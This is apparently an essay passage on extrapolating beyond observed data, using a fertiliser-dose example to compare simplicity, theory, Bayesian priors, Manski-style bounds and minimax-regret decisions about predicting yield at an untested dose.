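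Raising the Texas minimum wage to $9 is predicted to reduce teenage employment by 9.5 to 11 percentage points from about 29%, a loss of 33% to 38% of teenage jobs. In the model, a higher minimum can only rule out jobs, so the data determine the size of the effect but not its direction. If Texas did raise its minimum to $9, employment afterwards could be observed, but separating the effect of the increase from other changes would still require an estimate of what employment would have been at $7.25.

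## Arguments for choosing an assumption the data cannot test

Canen and Song's test can reject their weights where Texas has data, but not where it has none. In 1992, Manski made the same point about global restrictions in general. In the fertiliser trial, the researchers can rule out a straight line, but they can't choose between the parabola 10x − x²/2 and the curve that levels off at 50 from dose 10 onwards. At dose 12, the parabola gives 48 and the other curve gives 50.

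Two researchers who favour different curves could pool their data, repeat the trial with ten times as many fields, and still disagree about dose 12. Manski worries that each will become an advocate for one reading of the same data. He argues that the only useful things they can do are judge how plausible each curve is or collect data where the curves differ.

### Underdetermination and grue

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. An economist would say that the total partially identifies the number of oranges. Manski traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who warned that a hypothesis isn't probably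 true just because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since two conflicting hypotheses sometimes account for them about equally well.

Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, starts from David Hume's observation that past events place no logical limits on future ones. His best-known example is the invented colour word *grue*. An object is grue if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has examined it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but the first predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while the second predicts that they will be blue.

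*Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains why we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Then an object is green if it is grue and was examined before the date, or if it is bleen and was not. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would therefore have to mention a date to define green.

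Either the parabola or the plateau can be the constant curve, depending on which one the researchers measure from. If they record how far each average gain is above the parabola, the parabola becomes zero at every dose, and the plateau becomes zero up to dose 10 and (x − 10)²/2 after it. If they measure from the plateau instead, the plateau becomes zero at every dose, and the parabola departs from zero after dose 10.

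Goodman still thinks some predictions are better than others. In his view, nobody can guarantee a prediction in advance, but we can adjust our general rules and particular predictions until they agree, giving up whichever we are less willing to keep. Manski adds that a scientist who knows how colour depends on light, and assumes that the physical properties of objects are stable, can reasonably believe that emeralds will stay green. This belief rests on knowledge about light and matter, not on observing more emeralds. The researchers need a comparable reason for preferring one curve at dose 12.

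### Choosing the simplest hypothesis

Most people would choose the parabola over the countless curves m + c·g that match it up to dose 9, because it is simpler. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) defends preferring simplicity as a working practice. He concedes that any choice among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is partly arbitrary, but thinks scientists broadly agree that simplicity and fruitfulness are relevant.

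In 1997 the philosopher Richard Swinburne made the stronger claim that, other things being equal, the simplest available hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other, and so are its predictions. He regards this as a basic principle that we know independently of experience. It has some appeal here because, without a principle of some kind, c could be any number and no prediction at dose 12 would be better than another.

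Manski objects that neither Friedman nor Swinburne defines simplicity. The parabola needs only one formula and the plateau needs two, but the idea behind the plateau, that the crop responds until it has enough, is also simple. If no field can lose more than 50 units, the parabola must be wrong above a dose of about 24, where it falls below −50. Its simplicity doesn't help the researchers find out where it stops holding.

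Manski also knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, observe that simple and complex things coexist, as elementary particles and galaxies do. Manski further objects that Friedman never explains why a scientist should pick one hypothesis at all, instead of reporting what each plausible one predicts.

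Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Suppose a researcher chooses the best-fitting rule from a class of N candidates, and scales errors to lie between 0 and 1. In the most basic version of the theory, with 95% probability, every candidate's average error in a sample of n cases is within

√(ln(40N)/(2n))

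of its expected error on new cases. With 7,000 fields, this is about 0.02 for a class of ten rules and 0.13 for a class of 10¹⁰⁰. So someone who wants a good fit to be a reliable sign of good predictions has a reason to start from a small class. Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to regularisation, which gives up some fit in return for simplicity.

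This is a good reason to prefer simplicity on the support. But the theorem's new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, so none has a dose of 12. The parabola and the plateau could both belong to the class of ten rules, and the guarantee would apply equally to each.

### Letting theory supply the restriction

Economists more often appeal to theory. Aboutaleb and colleagues think the main purpose of theory is to justify global restrictions, and quote the economist Hal Varian's remark that "naive empiricism can only predict what has happened in the past".

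Suppose a shop sells 600 bottles of a drink a week at $5, the highest price on record, and a new tax would raise the price to $6. If demand falls as the price rises, then whatever the formula for demand, the shop will sell between 0 and 600 bottles a week at the new price, so the $1 tax will raise at most $600 a week from this shop.

Sometimes theory supports much more precise predictions. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and using it to calculate the energy needed for a rocket launch. This extrapolates far beyond the laboratory measurement, but physicists have checked the law of gravity at distances from the laboratory bench to the orbits of the planets. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast this with using a drug trial in adults to predict the drug's effect on infants, where scientists know only part of the mechanism.

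Most theories are more like the drug than the rocket, because people have tested them only over a limited range. In the fertiliser trial, "more nutrients mean more growth" is a reasonable theory up to dose 9 but wrong at dose 12. Demand can also rise with price if buyers take a high price as a sign of quality.

Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, examines how researchers extrapolate a policy's effect from one population to another. The assumptions they use need support, and Khosrowi finds that theory rarely supplies the exact form of a relationship or its coefficients. Researchers usually have to find further evidence, which can lead them into what the philosopher Daniel Steel called the extrapolator's circle, where they must learn so much about the new population that they already know the effect there and the original study becomes redundant. Similarly, the best evidence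 that the fertiliser curve remains a parabola up to dose 12 would be a trial with doses up to 12, but that trial would measure m(12) directly and make the assumption unnecessary.

They can avoid the circle if the further evidence is less direct. For example, a greenhouse experiment might show that plants absorb less and less of each extra unit of fertiliser, up to dose 20. This would give some support to diminishing returns, though it wouldn't measure the yield of a field. The field trial would then provide an upper bound of 52.5 on the yield at dose 12. Khosrowi notes that predicting the size of an effect generally takes stronger assumptions, and therefore more support, than predicting that there is one. For the same reason, concavity is easier to defend on theoretical grounds than a particular parabola.

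### Stating a prior over functions

Bayesian statisticians don't have to choose one curve. They assign each possible curve a probability before seeing the data, called the *prior*, and then update it. For any two curves,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one curve divided by their probability under the other. If we compare the straight line with the parabola, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the trial grows, so the prior soon hardly matters. If we compare the plateau with the parabola, the ratio is exactly 1 for a trial of any size.

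An agronomist who assigns a probability of 70% to the plateau and 30% to the parabola predicts 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 48 = 49.4 at dose 12. A colleague who reverses these probabilities predicts 48.6. Data from another million fields with doses up to 9 would not change either prediction.

A prior can also link the doses, so that the trial does affect the prediction at dose 12. Suppose the researchers believe that the average slope between doses 9 and 12 equals the slope at dose 9 plus a normally distributed deviation with mean zero and standard deviation τ. An unlimited trial would determine the height and slope at dose 9, which are 49.5 and 1, so they would predict 52.5 at dose 12, but the standard deviation of this prediction would still be 3τ. With τ = 0.5, the 95% interval is 49.6 to 55.4. With τ = 2, it is 40.7 to 64.3. Only the wider interval contains the true value, and they can't use the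 trial to choose τ, which concerns only doses above 9. Similarly, Pfister and Bühlmann point out that if a prior rules out curves whose derivatives go outside certain limits, no amount of data will make those curves possible again.

Priors have an advantage over bounds, which treat every value between the end points alike. An agronomist who considers a gain of 50 far more likely than one of 20 can express this in a prior and use it to calculate expected profits. Manski accepts this approach for decision makers who find their prior credible. A prior might be credible if, say, researchers had tried high doses on fifty similar crops and 35 had levelled off. But Dominitz and Manski think there is often little basis for choosing a prior where data are missing.

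One way to avoid a personal choice is to turn simplicity into a prior. Dominitz and Manski criticise one such proposal, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who give complex environments less weight than simple ones. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the weight. But the length depends on the programming language, and the plateau could have the shorter program in a language with a built-in plateau function. The usual defence is that changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which enough data will outweigh. This defence works on the support but not at dose 12, because the likelihood ratio between the two curves stays at 1.

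### Reporting bounds under several assumptions

Manski recommends that researchers first report what follows from the data and weak assumptions, then show what each stronger assumption adds, rather than choose a single hypothesis. His reason is that the more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusions become, a principle he calls the law of decreasing credibility.

The table applies this to dose 12. Each assumption implies the ones above it.

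| Assumption | Average gain at dose 12 |
|---|---|
| Gains lie between −50 and 200 | −50 to 200 |
| Also, returns diminish up to dose 20 | 22.4 to 52.5 |
| Also, the second derivative never falls below −2 | 43.5 to 52.5 |
| Also, it never falls below −1 | 48 to 52.5 |
| Also, it is always −1 | 48 |

An assumption can't be more likely to be true than one it implies, so credibility can't rise as we go down the table. But the law doesn't help us compare two assumptions when neither implies the other, as with monotonicity and concavity. In the fertiliser trial, only concavity holds at dose 12.

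Manski calls extrapolating from untenable assumptions "wishful extrapolation". A researcher who reported only the last row of the table, without a reason to expect the curve to keep bending at the same rate, could be accused of this. If a rival reported 50 with equal confidence, the two researchers would be engaged in what Manski calls "dueling certitudes". Manski blames both habits on the rewards that the scientific community and the public give for strong conclusions.

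A common complaint about bounds is that they are too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the largest error that missing survey answers could cause, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Dominitz and Manski report, for example, that American election polls now commonly have response rates below 2%. Without an assumption about the people who don't respond, the bounds on a candidate's support in such a poll are at least 98 percentage points wide.

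Manski replies that wide bounds accurately describe how little the data and the credible assumptions establish, and that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still agree on these bounds. Many assumptions are also stronger than assuming nothing but weaker than assuming that nonrespondents are just like respondents. Suppose 52% of respondents support the candidate, and support among the 98% who didn't respond differs from this by at most 5 points. Then overall support is between 47.1% and 56.9%. Like L, the figure of 5 points needs a defence, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

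A one-sided bound can be enough for a decision. Suppose a unit of fertiliser costs what 1.2 units of yield are worth. Raising the dose from 9 to 12 then costs the equivalent of 3.6 units of yield, but under concavity it adds at most 3 to the average gain. The farmer should therefore prefer dose 9 to dose 12, even though concavity alone gives no lower bound on m(12).

### Predicting and deciding within the bounds

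Monotonicity and concavity together imply that m(12) lies between 49.5 and 52.5. When the farmer needs a single number, a prediction of 51, the midpoint, can be off by at most 1.5. Any other prediction could be off by more, because it is farther from one end of the range.

This is why Pfister and Bühlmann recommend the midpoint. They state their result for the squared error in predicting an individual outcome, which at dose 12 is

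E(y − p)² = variance of y + (m(12) − p)².

The prediction affects only the last term, and choosing the midpoint minimizes that term's worst-case value, here 1.5² = 2.25. The assumption doesn't limit the variance of outcomes at untried doses, so the guarantee covers only the error in the mean. It also holds only if the bounds are right. The true average at dose 12 is 48, so a prediction of 51 is off by 3, twice the supposed maximum of 1.5.

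In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that out-of-sample (OOS) evaluation should cover more than cross-validation does, which uses only one sample from one population. They would evaluate a prediction method across all the samples it might learn from, all the populations that might produce those samples, and all the future populations for which someone might want a prediction. For each possible pair of training and future populations, they calculate the method's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best possible prediction. They favour the method whose largest regret is smallest.

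With squared error, regret is the variance of the prediction across samples plus the square of its average error. In an unlimited trial the variance disappears, so we can compare predictions at dose 12 by their largest possible error. The table compares four predictions this way for three sets of possible values of m(12).

| Prediction | 49.5 to 52.5 (increasing and concave) | 43.5 to 52.5 (second derivative from −2 to 0) | 19.5 to 79.5 (L = 10) |
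|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 49.5 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 51 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 31.5 |
| 52.5 | 3 | 9 | 33 |

Under each assumption, the best prediction is the midpoint of that assumption's interval: 51, 48 or 49.5. The 48 matches the true value only by coincidence. Researchers who use this method must still choose an assumption, and they must state which future populations they consider possible. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the calculations are often demanding. Manski also concedes that decision theory cannot deal with possibilities nobody has thought of, and Mill had already suspected that there were many of these.

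Regret can also guide the choice of a dose. Suppose a farming cooperative must choose between dose 9, where the average gain is 49.5, and dose 12, where the extra fertiliser costs almost nothing. Under *maximin*, the cooperative picks the dose whose worst possible outcome is better. Under *minimax regret*, it picks the dose with the smaller maximum shortfall from the better choice.

| Criterion | m(12) from 48 to 52.5 | m(12) from 43.5 to 52.5 |
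|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Dose 9 | Dose 9 |
| Minimax regret, same dose everywhere | Dose 12 | Dose 9 |
| Minimax regret, doses may differ | Dose 12 on two thirds of fields | Dose 12 on one third of fields |

With the narrower bounds, choosing dose 9 could forgo 3 units and choosing dose 12 could lose 1.5, so minimax regret favours dose 12. With the wider bounds, choosing dose 12 could lose 6, so it favours dose 9. If the cooperative can split its fields, it should give dose 12 to a share equal to

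3 ÷ (3 + largest possible loss from dose 12).

Manski compares splitting the fields to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. With the wider bounds, a split limits regret to an average of 2 units per field, instead of the 3 or 6 possible when all fields are treated the same way.

Dose 9 is actually better by 1.5 units, so maximin happens to give the right choice in both cases. But two reasonable criteria can give different recommendations, and changing the limit on the second derivative from −1 to −2 reverses one of them, so the untestable assumption still affects the decision.

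### Where to collect new data

If the cooperative split its fields at random, it would also learn how the crop responds to dose 12. Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data shows how valuable this kind of information can be. They consider predicting the average of an outcome between 0 and 1 when some people's outcomes are missing. If a share q of people have observable outcomes, and the sample contains K of these, the midpoint prediction counts each missing outcome as ½ and has a maximum regret of

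¼·[q²/K + (1 − q)²].

With 100 observed outcomes and 20% missing, this is 0.0116. Increasing the observed outcomes to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.0100, while keeping 100 but reducing the missing share to 10% lowers it to 0.0045. Researchers with a limited budget may therefore do better to follow up with people who didn't respond than to survey many more people in the same way.

In the fertiliser trial, the corresponding choice is between testing more fields at the old doses and testing some at new ones. Manski advised in 1992 to sample where the rival models' predictions differ. At doses x above 10, the plateau exceeds the parabola by (x − 10)²/2. The table shows how many fields at a single dose would put the two predictions four standard errors apart if individual gains have a standard deviation of 10.

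| Dose | Difference between the curves | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 11 | 0.5 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 2 | 400 |
| 15 | 12.5 | About 10 |

Testing at dose 15 requires by far the fewest fields to distinguish these two curves, but it is less useful if both are wrong. Another curve could match the parabola at dose 15 and differ from it at dose 12. Knowing m(15) would then help with m(12) only under a further assumption, such as concavity. If the farmer only cares about dose 12, it is safest to test dose 12. An average over 400 fields would have a standard error of 0.5 and require no assumption about the curve, whereas data from the 7,000 fields in the original trial could not distinguish between 48 and 50.
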